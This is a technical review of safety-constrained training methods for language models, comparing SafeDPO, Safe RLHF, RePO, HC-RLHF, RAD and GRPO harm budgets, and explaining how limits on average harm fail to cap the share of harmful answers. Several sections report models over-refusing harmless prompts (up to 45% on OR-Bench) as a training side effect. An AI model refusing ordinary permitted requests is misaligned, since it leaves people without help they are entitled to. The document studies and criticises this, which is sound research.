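The first term trains the model to refuse even after a harmful opening of random length k. The second makes the complete harmful answer less likely. Each term depends on the probability of only one answer, so the first term gets worse whenever the refusal becomes less likely, no matter what happens to the harmful answer. A weighted version emphasizes words that mark a refusal, such as "Sorry". On Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both versions kept the success rate of prefilling attacks low at every length tested, from 3 to 25 tokens. Zhao and colleagues also add a likelihood term on ordinary instructions, because neither of the first two terms protects helpfulness.

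### SafeDPO and constrained DPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, aim for something stronger than a higher refusal rate. They require the model to give unsafe answers a probability of exactly zero, and they claim to solve this problem without relaxing it. In theory, the solution comes from setting the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe

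SafeDPO edits the preference data because a model can't be trained on an infinite penalty directly. It keeps a pair unchanged if the preferred answer is safe, swaps the labels if only the dispreferred answer is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It then runs ordinary DPO on the edited pairs, with an optional margin Δ that requires a larger gap between safe and unsafe answers.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that, for every prompt, the reference model assigns safe answers a probability of at least some fixed δ. Both assumptions are mild, since a refusal is nearly always possible. The derivation also relies on correct safety labels and on the Bradley–Terry model. It describes the best possible distribution, which training may not reach.

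The optimum itself is not very demanding. Kim and colleagues also show that a finite penalty C on unsafe answers keeps their total probability below ε if

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β · ln[(1 − δ)/δ] + β · ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, a penalty of about 2.15 is enough. However, it is difficult to train a neural network to reach that optimum from a limited set of pairs. A softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, and the loss on a safe–unsafe pair keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so it has no minimum at finite scores. SafeDPO's loss also still depends on differences between scores, and SafeDPO keeps pairs in which both answers are safe, including those in which both are refusals. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the kind of displacement Razin and colleagues found.

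The experiments suggest that the result depends on the path of training as well as on the optimum. Δ doesn't change the optimum in theory, but a Δ of 50 made the model less helpful, and adding a margin of 10 to ordinary DPO on harmlessness preferences raised the share of harmless answers from 76.8% to 93.9%.

SafeDPO still did well on its own benchmark. A separate cost model rated 97.2% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter SafeDPO model as harmless, and human annotators rated 94.3% as safe, against 43% for the model before preference training. The annotators' helpfulness ratings fell from 86.8% to 49.9%, partly because many of the questions were requests for harmful help. On XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, GPT-5.1 classified every answer to the unsafe prompts as harmless. But the SafeDPO model fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless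 prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained with DPO on harmlessness preferences.

Constrained DPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits the average cost of the model's answers, a relaxation that SafeDPO does not use. It combines DPO with updates to a Lagrange multiplier on that cost. Kim and colleagues object that a limit on the average still allows some unsafe answers. They also concede that such relaxations may lead to less over-refusal, which fits their XSTest results. Models trained with methods of this type refused 1.2% to 3.2% of the harmless prompts there, but about 15% of their answers to the unsafe prompts were harmful.

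### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Razin and colleagues' safety experiment on newer models. Tests from 2026 suggest that preferred answers still lose probability under DPO, but that refusals don't necessarily become rarer.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) make the broadest comparison, in *Suan*. They trained eight base models, including Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, first to follow instructions and then on preference pairs built from answers labelled safe or unsafe. The table gives the range across the eight models.

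| Training | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 37.2–42.3% | 2.7–6.7% | 1.5–2.4% |
| DPO | 2.8–5.6% | 13.6–37.4% | 11.1–45.4% |
| SafeDPO | 2.2–7.6% | 15.6–20.1% | 10.9–26.7% |
| Suan | 7.7–15.5% | 5.2–9.7% | 3.3–5.0% |

The likelihood of the preferred answers fell clearly under both DPO and SafeDPO on Gemma-2, the only model for which it was plotted. Yet DPO made unsafe answers much rarer on every model, so the lost probability presumably went mostly to other refusals. The problem was instead excessive refusal, as models trained with DPO refused up to 45% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. These results don't contradict Razin and colleagues, whose models already refused most harmful requests and therefore produced many preference pairs in which both answers were refusals.

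Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, adds a penalty that keeps each answer's probability close to its reference value:

β · Σ ln cosh(½ · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]), summed over the two answers

If both log-probabilities fall by 2, DPO's loss doesn't change, but this sum rises from 0 to 0.87. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because its settings were tuned partly on XSTest while the other methods used default settings. Training also used small add-on weights on compressed models, which may understate SafeDPO's performance.

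Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it in Hausa on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The measured refusal rate on harmful prompts was 100% before training and after every kind of training, so the test couldn't have detected a rise. Much of that score was measurement error. The judge only labelled answers safe or unsafe, so when the untrained model failed to engage with a prompt, as it often did, that counted as a refusal.

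The other measures did change. Fine-tuning on 3,000 human-corrected answers raised over-refusal from 9.6% to 40.5%, and DPO then brought it down to 11.0%. But DPO also lowered the language quality of the refusals, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.238 to 0.023, almost back to the untrained model's 0.021. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that DPO rewards one answer's advantage over another and doesn't reward writing good Hausa. They didn't measure the answers' probabilities, so likelihood displacement is only a possible cause of the drop in quality. Adding 7,000 machine-translated examples, whose pairs contained two safe answers, left over-refusal after DPO at 11.0%.

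Other work supports choosing pairs carefully. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs of contrasting answers worked better than training it on the larger set they came from. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to learn from pairs with similar answers instead of discarding them. Their method makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each one raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's, and then updates the model in a direction estimated from these checks. DPO's loss, by contrast, doesn't require the preferred answer's probability to rise. The method improved general preference scores, but those scores don't show how it affects refusals.

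Refusals can also fall when the preference data has little to do with safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Across three sets of unsafe prompts, refusals fell by 9.1 percentage points overall, or by 6.8 points if the last part of the model's pretraining had included safety material. This may simply be because voters like helpful answers. A developer who has already reached the desired refusal rate therefore needs to measure it again after any later preference training.

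## What does a limit on average harm leave uncontrolled?

A limit on average harm does not control how many answers are harmful or how bad the worst ones are, because very safe answers can offset them in the average. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), the best-known method for training a language model under a safety constraint, uses such a limit, and researchers still start from it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Safe RLHF's objective the standard one for constrained training, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) begins with the same problem.

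### The Safe RLHF problem

Safe RLHF extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness, and they also label each answer safe or unsafe. Developers train a reward model r on the helpfulness comparisons. They train a cost model c on the harmfulness comparisons and the labels, so that harmful answers should get positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They then train the language model to

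maximise the average of r(x, y) − β·KL, subject to the average of c(x, y) ≤ d

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model samples, and the KL term keeps the model close to its starting point. The limit d is usually zero, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces it.

A developer would presumably prefer a stricter condition, c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, state this condition and explain that researchers relax it to an average because it is hard to satisfy with a neural network. Strictly speaking, a softmax can't satisfy it. But capping the share of harmful answers, the average of 1[c > 0], would also relax the condition while staying much closer to it.

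Safe RLHF averages c itself, which is equivalent to using the linear surrogate φ(z) = z that Zafar and colleagues used for fairness. This choice isn't necessary, because the score-function gradient also works with an indicator in place of c.

The linear surrogate is not a majorizer, so keeping it under a limit does not cap the rate. If harmless answers all cost −s and harmful ones all cost h, the average stays at or below zero as long as the harmful share is at most s/(s + h):

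| Cost of each harmless answer | Cost of each harmful answer | Largest harmful share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 17% |
| −5 | 5 | 50% |
| −20 | 5 | 80% |

Making the harmless answers safer therefore leaves room for more harmful ones. A limit on the average can also be too strict. If one answer in 100 has a harm score of 1,000 and the rest have scores of −10, the average is 0.1 and the model violates the limit, although 99% of its answers are harmless.

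### Evidence that safe answers pay for harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe answers to some prompts offsetting harmful answers to others. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although half its answers are harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues point out that a model can be overly restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others.

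To test this in practice, they picked training prompts on which Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, already had an average cost below zero even though nearly half of its answers were harmful. Safe RLHF therefore put little pressure on the model to change those answers. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still harmful.

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sets negative costs to zero before averaging. It maximises

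average of r(x, y) − λ · average of max(0, c(x, y))

along with the usual KL term. For the costs of −10 and 5, the new average is 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the harmful one. The weight λ grows by a step size times this average and never shrinks, although RePO stops it at a maximum.

In each batch, harmless answers affect RePO's update only through their helpfulness. For harmful answers, the update weights helpfulness and cost in the ratio 1 to λ. At λ = 15, the maximum in the Alpaca runs, cost has about 94% of the weight. In these runs, a third of Safe RLHF's answers remained harmful, while RePO left only a few harmful answers per batch.

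Peng and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be harmless, but in their proof λ can grow without limit. If λ has a maximum, RePO becomes a penalty method, and the average of max(0, c) can be small even when a large share of answers is harmful. For example, if c is 0.1 for every answer, the average is 0.1 but every answer counts as harmful.

Still, RePO gave more harmless answers than Safe RLHF on both models tested:

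| Model and training | Average cost | Harmless, by cost model | Harmless, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | n/a |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | n/a |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
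| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca results fit the idea of compensation best. Safe RLHF and RePO have similar average costs there, but the cost model classifies 9.4% of the Safe RLHF model's answers as harmful, against 3.9% of the RePO model's. On Llama, RePO also has a much lower average cost, so some of its advantage may come from stronger safety training in general.

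The comparison has other weaknesses. The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF was one already released by Dai and colleagues, and on Llama, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. The cost model that supplied the training signal also produced the counts in the third column. GPT-4o was an independent judge, but it rated mostly different prompts, and it still rated 28% of RePO's answers on Alpaca as unsafe. The study reports no over-refusal rate, so we can't tell from it whether RePO made the models refuse too much.

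### Rectifying after averaging

It matters whether the rectifier comes before or after the average. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, put it after, and maximise

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d)

with a fixed λ. For the costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, this penalty is zero, whereas RePO's is 2.5λ. Safe answers can therefore still pay for harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer. They argue that a limit on every answer would make the optimisation brittle.

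Pandit and colleagues' method removes the need to update a multiplier. According to their theorem, if every reward lies between −R and R and the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε, the best model for the penalised objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. The correct condition is λ ≥ 2R/ε. To see why, suppose λ = R/ε, and the developer can choose between a model with reward −R that exactly meets the limit and one with reward R that exceeds it by 1.5ε. The second model scores R − 1.5R = −0.5R, which is higher than −R, so training picks it. Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment, so neither condition guarantees that the models they trained stay within ε of the limit.

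Their cost model probably does more than the penalty to prevent compensation. It outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, so no answer can have a negative cost. A limit on the average cost therefore also loosely caps the share of high-cost answers. If the limit is 0.05, at most 10% of answers can have a cost of 0.5 or more, because those answers alone would bring the average to 0.05.

They trained this cost model on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe instead of on comparisons. Comparisons make the zero point of the scale unreliable, because one of two harmless answers must always be ranked as more harmful. In their example with five answers, this pushes a harmless answer above zero even though the training also uses its label.

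In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the resulting model beat Safe RLHF 59.5% of the time on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, it gave 106 safe answers, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, though the new cost model scored the answers. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so these results don't show what the penalty contributes.

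### More confidence about the same average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of Safe RLHF, which is that the average cost on the training prompts may be lower than the true average. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

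average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

It then runs a safety test on the prompts it set aside. The model passes if

average cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m ≤ τ

where m is the number of answers tested and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is then at most a chosen δ, provided that the sample average is roughly normal and users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

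The guarantee doesn't limit the share of harmful answers. Suppose half of a model's 4,000 test answers have a harm score of −10.5 and half have a score of 9.5, where positive scores are harmful. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 1.28 × 10/√4,000 ≈ 0.2, so the upper bound on the average is about −0.3. This is below zero, so the model passes even though half its answers are harmful. More test data would shrink the margin but wouldn't make fewer of the model's answers harmful.

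The pessimistic limit used in training discourages spread in harm, so in principle it could cap the share of harmful answers. Cantelli's inequality shows that if average harm plus k standard deviations is at most τ, no more than 1/(1 + k²) of answers can have harm of τ or more. A 5% cap would need k ≈ 4.4. But with a batch of 64, 4,000 test prompts and the scaling that Chittepu and colleagues recommend, k would be about 0.7, which allows up to 68% of answers to reach or exceed τ.

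A limit on average cost also depends on where the cost scale puts zero. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. Comparisons depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well but change which answers fall below zero and which models pass the test. The method therefore gives high confidence about an average on a scale whose zero point the data don't fix.

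HC-RLHF seems to achieve its stated purpose. In 30 small training runs with δ = 0.1, it never returned a model whose average harm exceeded the limit. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the 10% that δ allows. In single runs at five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

### Comparing whole distributions

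Some of the same researchers propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares a model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*). Suppose both models' answers are sorted from lowest to highest cost. If the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every rank, the reference model's costs have first-order stochastic dominance over the new model's. The share of answers above any given level of harm is then no larger for the new model than for the reference model.

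Dominance would rule out paying for worse answers with better ones, because an improvement at one rank can't excuse a deterioration at another. But RAD does not train on dominance. It measures the gap at each quantile q, which is the rank expressed as a fraction, and requires only that the positive gaps add up to enough:

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the new model's cost at quantile q and Q_ref(q) is the reference model's. The formula ignores quantiles at which the new model is worse. Take κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, and a reference model with an average cost of zero:

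| Model | Cost of the safer half | Cost of the more harmful half | Total of positive gaps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −5 | 5 | n/a | 0 |
| A | −15 | −5 | 10 | −10 |
| B | −25 | 45 | 10 | 10 |

Model A improves everywhere, while Model B makes half of its answers far more harmful and raises the average cost, yet both satisfy the constraint equally well. Even if Model B's harmful answers had a cost of 1,000, the total would still be 10.

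RAD's constraint is weaker than the average limit it replaces. The fall in average cost equals the sum of the positive gaps minus the sum of the reverse gaps, where the new model is worse. If the average falls by 10, the positive gaps must add up to at least 10, so every model that meets the average limit also meets RAD's constraint. Model B meets RAD's constraint but not the average limit.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the total does not certify dominance, and their guarantee of lower risk requires the reverse gaps to vanish. They say these gaps typically approach zero as training converges, but their main results report only the difference between the two totals. The constraint does little to close the reverse gaps because the slope of max(0, Q_ref − Q) is zero wherever the new model is worse, apart from some nonzero slope introduced by the smoothing that RAD uses to compute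 gradients.

Limiting the total of the reverse gaps would be closer to the stated goal, because the total is zero exactly when dominance holds. Even dominance would only keep the harmful share from exceeding the reference model's, which was 45% in these experiments.

RAD can also weight the quantiles. If it weights only the worst ones, it targets conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction of answers. The total still excludes reverse gaps within that fraction, but improvements among the safest answers no longer count.

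The experiments support the weighting more than they support the basic constraint. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds per method and used the cost model to measure the share of safe answers. This share was 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for unweighted RAD. RAD with weight only on the worst quantiles reached 97%, and four gentler weightings that favour high costs reached 94% to 96%. A version that concentrated on a single quantile reached 88%.

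The version that reached 97% gave fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF, even though its average cost was higher. A limit on average cost doesn't control how many answers are harmful. This version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, and its advantage was unclear on HarmBench, where GPT-4o-mini preferred its answers 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9% of the time, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

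### Limiting the share of degraded answers

Entesari and Fazlyab, in a study from September 2026, constrain a share instead of an average. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a model on new data and wants to keep its existing safety. The developer has a fixed set of prompts with safe answers. For each of these answers ỹ, the degradation is

Δ = ln π₀(ỹ) − ln π(ỹ)

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π the model during it. A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less likely. The chance constraint allows at most a fraction α of the answers to degrade by more than τ.

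They replace the indicator with a majorizer, the hinge max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ)), and require its average to be at most α. In the main experiments τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) simplifies to 10Δ, so the constraint becomes

10 · average of max(0, Δ) ≤ 0.05

This also limits an average, but improvements on some examples can't offset degradation on others. It has the same form as RePO's penalty, with degradation in place of cost. It implies the chance constraint but is much stricter. If one example in 100 degrades by 0.6 and the others don't degrade, the left side is 10 × 0.6/100 = 0.06, which exceeds the limit of 0.05 even though only 1% of examples are in violation. If every example degrades by 0.01, the left side is 0.1, twice the limit, even though no example is in violation.

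To enforce the constraint, Entesari and Fazlyab correct each gradient step. Let g be the average hinge minus α, and let d₀ be the direction that ordinary fine-tuning would take. They use the closest direction d that satisfies

∇g·d ≤ −κ·g

where κ is a positive constant. If d₀ already satisfies this, they leave it alone. Otherwise they subtract just enough of the constraint's gradient:

d = d₀ − λ·∇g, with λ = (∇g·d₀ + κ·g)/‖∇g‖²

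Suppose the model is at its limit, so g = 0, and ∇g = (1, 1). The ordinary step, d₀ = (1, 0), would raise g. The formula gives λ = 0.5 and d = (0.5, −0.5), which moves along the limit. Because λ depends only on the current step, it doesn't lag behind violations as a multiplier can. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the learning rate, so each step is meant to bring a linear estimate of g to zero or below, much like the constrained steps of Khatti and colleagues.

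The guarantee that the model stays within the limit assumes very small steps and exact values of g and its gradient. The experiments estimated g and its gradient from batches of 10 safety examples. In a batch that small, a single example past the threshold adds more than 0.1 to the average hinge, so the batch exceeds a 5% limit that the full dataset might easily meet. The runs also used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and can distort the correction. Each step took about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

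### What the constraint preserved

Entesari and Fazlyab tested three instruction-following models. They trained each one on 5,000 answers labelled safe, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave it 700 new harmful prompts and counted an answer as harmful if a classifier put the probability of any type of harm above 40%. The table shows the harmful share when the ordinary task was SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive.

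| Model | Original | After training on safe answers | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept each model about as harmful as it was just before fine-tuning. On Qwen-3.5-4B, accuracy on the film reviews was only slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, at 95.7% compared with 97.3%. Two existing defences that use no chance constraint were nearly as effective at limiting harm, with harmful shares of 36.3% and 37.1%.

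But for Llama and the larger Qwen, the preliminary training on safe answers had made the models more harmful, and the constraint then preserved that higher level of harm. Both finished well above the original models in harmfulness. This may be because many of the answers labelled safe respond to the request instead of refusing it, so training on them made the models less likely to refuse. The constraint can't detect this because it measures only whether the safe answers have become less likely since the preliminary training.

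The same weakness appears in Qwen-3.5-4B when constrained fine-tuning starts from a safer model. A different preliminary method lowered the harmful share to 20.4%, but constrained fine-tuning then raised it to 37.8%, higher than the 34.0% reached from the less safe starting point. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the likelihood of the stored answers does not fully capture the extra safety. They add that they had not retuned the settings and that the new starting model may need a smaller τ.

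The settings had surprisingly little effect. The harmful share stayed between 30.0% and 32.0% as α rose from 1% to 20%, with no clear trend. Entesari and Fazlyab present this as robustness, but it also means a developer can't use α to choose a level of harm. This may be partly because some settings require more than preservation. With τ = 0 and β = 10, the hinge equals 1 for an answer that has not degraded, so the starting model is already far over the limit and the correction pushes it to make the safe answers more likely than before. The same happens with β = 1 and τ = 0.1, where the hinge starts at 0.9.

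On harder tasks, the constraint limited what the model learned. When the ordinary task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-3.5-4B reached 63.3% accuracy with a harmful share of 63.7%. Constrained fine-tuning held the harmful share to 36.0%, but accuracy was 26.7%, slightly below the original model's 28.0%. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried an ordinary multiplier, which avoids the extra computation. It gave about the same accuracy on all three tasks, but a higher harmful share on GSM8K (38.0% against 30.3% in that comparison).

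### Limiting the share of harmful answers

Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying their constraint to the model's own answers, scored by another model. The constraint would then limit something much closer to the rate of harmful answers. A developer could also keep the Safe RLHF problem and replace the cost c with 1[c > 0], which makes the limit d a cap on the share of answers the cost model classifies as harmful.

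Such a cap gives a sparse training signal when harmful answers are rare, and it treats a mildly harmful answer the same as a catastrophic one. Adding a limit on the average of max(0, c) would partly account for severity. The studies above do not compare these options, so it is unclear how much each would reduce helpfulness.

A cap on the share of harmful answers also averages over prompts. If 2% of prompts are about medication, a 2% cap allows every answer about medication to be harmful if all the others are harmless. Separate caps for each topic would prevent this, but each needs its own multiplier and enough prompts to measure the rate of harmful answers. With 100 prompts on a topic and a true rate of 2%, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a developer could not reliably tell whether the model meets a 2% cap.

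## Why can a training budget for harm or refusals miss its target?

A training budget sets maximum acceptable rates of harmful answers and over-refusal, and enforces each limit with its own Lagrange multiplier. It can miss its target because a multiplier responds to a biased estimate of the rate, or because the multiplier never affects the model's update. Han demonstrated both failures in November 2026 on a small model that reads images and text, and largely fixed them.

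### How the budget enters training

Han trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to predict the reward and compare each answer with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group advantage introduced earlier,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation.

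In Han's version, a scorer estimates the probability p_h that an answer gives real help with a harmful request. For harmless requests, it estimates the probability p_r that the answer declines and the probability p_f that it is useful. The reward before any penalty is

1 − p_h for harmful requests, and 0.65·p_f + 0.35·(1 − p_r) for harmless ones.

The budget subtracts λ_h·p_h from the first and λ_r·p_r from the second. The multipliers follow the update described in the first section, with both limits at 10%, a step size of 0.5 and a cap of 10.

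The penalty and the multiplier use the same probabilities without thresholding them, so both updates work on the same quantity, unlike in the proxy-Lagrangian. Any difference between those probabilities and the truth is measurement error.

### A good ranking with the wrong level

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the reward works if the scorer ranks those answers correctly. The multiplier compares the average score with a limit, so the scores must also be right on average. A scorer can rank answers well but score them too high or too low on average, and the reverse can also happen.

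Han's main scorer was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model used without further training. It ranked harmful answers above other answers 84% to 90% of the time. But on harmless requests, its average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled refusal rate was 0.02.

To see where such a scorer leads, let h be the true rate, b the scorer's bias and ε the limit. The multiplier compares h + b with ε. It can come to rest in three ways:

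- Between zero and its cap, it rests only if h + b = ε, so the true rate is ε − b.
- At zero, it rests if h + b ≤ ε, so the true rate is at most ε − b and the penalty is off.
- At its cap, it rests if h + b ≥ ε, so the true rate is at least ε − b and the cap determines the strength of the penalty.

Training therefore aims at ε − b instead of ε. With a 10% limit, a scorer that reads 4 points too high leads to an actual rate of 6%, and one that reads 4 points too low leads to 14%. This bias disappears if software can count the event directly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) limits how often an agent exceeds its allowance. In that case, if the multiplier settles between its bounds, the rate of exceeding the allowance equals the limit.

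For refusals, the bias is b = 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16, so the target is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. No model can refuse −6% of requests, so the multiplier keeps rising. Han found that the bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 in every quarter of a run, though it could in principle shrink as the model changes. A steady reading of 0.18 adds 0.04 to the multiplier per step, or 3.2 over the 80 training steps. At that rate, the multiplier would reach its cap of 10 after about 250 steps. In one run it reached 2.8, although the model was refusing only 2% of harmless requests.

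The needless pressure against refusing also weakened the limit on harm, presumably because a model that learns not to refuse harmless requests also refuses fewer harmful ones.

Han then tested the three resting states by distorting the scores. Raising every probability to the same power changes the scores' level but keeps their order. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.62 when raised to the power 0.3, and 0.008 when raised to the power 3. The experiment used Jev, the commercial judge from the comparison of probabilities and verdicts, and distorted only the scores used in the penalty and the multiplier's update.

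| Scores used | Average harm score | Final harm multiplier | Harmful answers on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| p^0.3 (too high) | 0.46 | 10.0 | 7.1% |
| p (unchanged) | 0.16 | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| p³ (too low) | 0.05 | 0 | 12.2% |

The last column averages three random seeds. The multipliers come from one of them, but every seed ended in the same state. With the inflated scores, both multipliers rose to the cap. Harm was low because of the cap, so a somewhat looser or tighter budget would probably have produced the same model. With the deflated scores, the harm multiplier returned to zero, and the models were no safer than models trained without a budget.

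### How standardisation cancels the multiplier

Even a perfect scorer doesn't help if the multiplier has no effect on the model. On a harmful request, the reward minus the penalty is

rᵢ = 1 − (1 + λ)·pᵢ

where pᵢ is the harm score of answer i and λ is the harm multiplier. Subtracting the group's mean gives −(1 + λ)(pᵢ − p̄). The group's standard deviation is (1 + λ) times the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO divides one by the other, and 1 + λ cancels:

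Aᵢ = −(pᵢ − p̄)/std(p)

Suppose four answers have harm scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Harm score | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 3 | Advantage, either λ | Undivided, λ = 0 | Undivided, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.45 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −1.34 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

Raising the multiplier λ from 0 to 3 spreads the rewards four times as far apart, but standardisation leaves the advantages unchanged. The multiplier is meant to make harmful requests count for more relative to harmless ones, so it has no effect here.

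The cancellation is exact only if the penalty uses the same scores as the rest of the reward. If the penalty uses corrected scores, λ changes the mix of corrected and uncorrected scores, but both rank the answers in nearly the same order, and the total still has a standard deviation of 1. In Han's runs with corrected scores and ordinary GRPO, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the models still gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% for models trained without a budget.

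Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) encountered the same cancellation for a different reason in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. They wanted to scale up the reward for correct answers on hard prompts, but when rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. They therefore apply the factor after standardising.

The simplest fix is to set s = 1, a variant called Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes the omitted division as the only difference in how Dr. GRPO and GRPO compute advantages. The multiplier then scales the update correctly, as the last two columns show. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a poor compromise, because a larger harm multiplier increases s and so weakens the training signal from harmless requests. When Han tried it, test harm was 8.3% without a budget and 7.5%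 with the corrected budget, a difference that could be chance.

### Standardising each objective separately

A second repair comes from Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, published in February. They standardise the reward and each cost separately within the group and only then combine them:

Aᵢ = z(reward)ᵢ − λ·z(cost)ᵢ

where z means "subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation". The multiplier comes after the division, so nothing cancels it. Their costs are indicators, so each limit is a cap on a rate.

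They also identify a problem with standardising the sum when there are several constraints. All the components share one denominator, so changing one multiplier also changes the weight of the reward and of every other constraint in that group. The direction and size of these changes depend on how the rewards and costs vary together among that group's answers.

However, separate standardisation changes the objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing by a cost's standard deviation gives rare violations more weight than they have in the original Lagrangian, just as ordinary GRPO gives extra weight to rare refusals. The multiplier still depends on how the plain violation rate compares with the limit, so if it settles between its bounds, the rate matches the limit, but the model may not be the most useful one that meets it.

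Training can also miss a budget by being too strict, as happened in a simple simulation. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal while keeping its rates of stepping on lava and of letting its battery run low at or below 1% each. With the summed reward, both rates fell almost to zero early in training even though the multipliers were small, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. With separate standardisation, the rates rose toward their limits.

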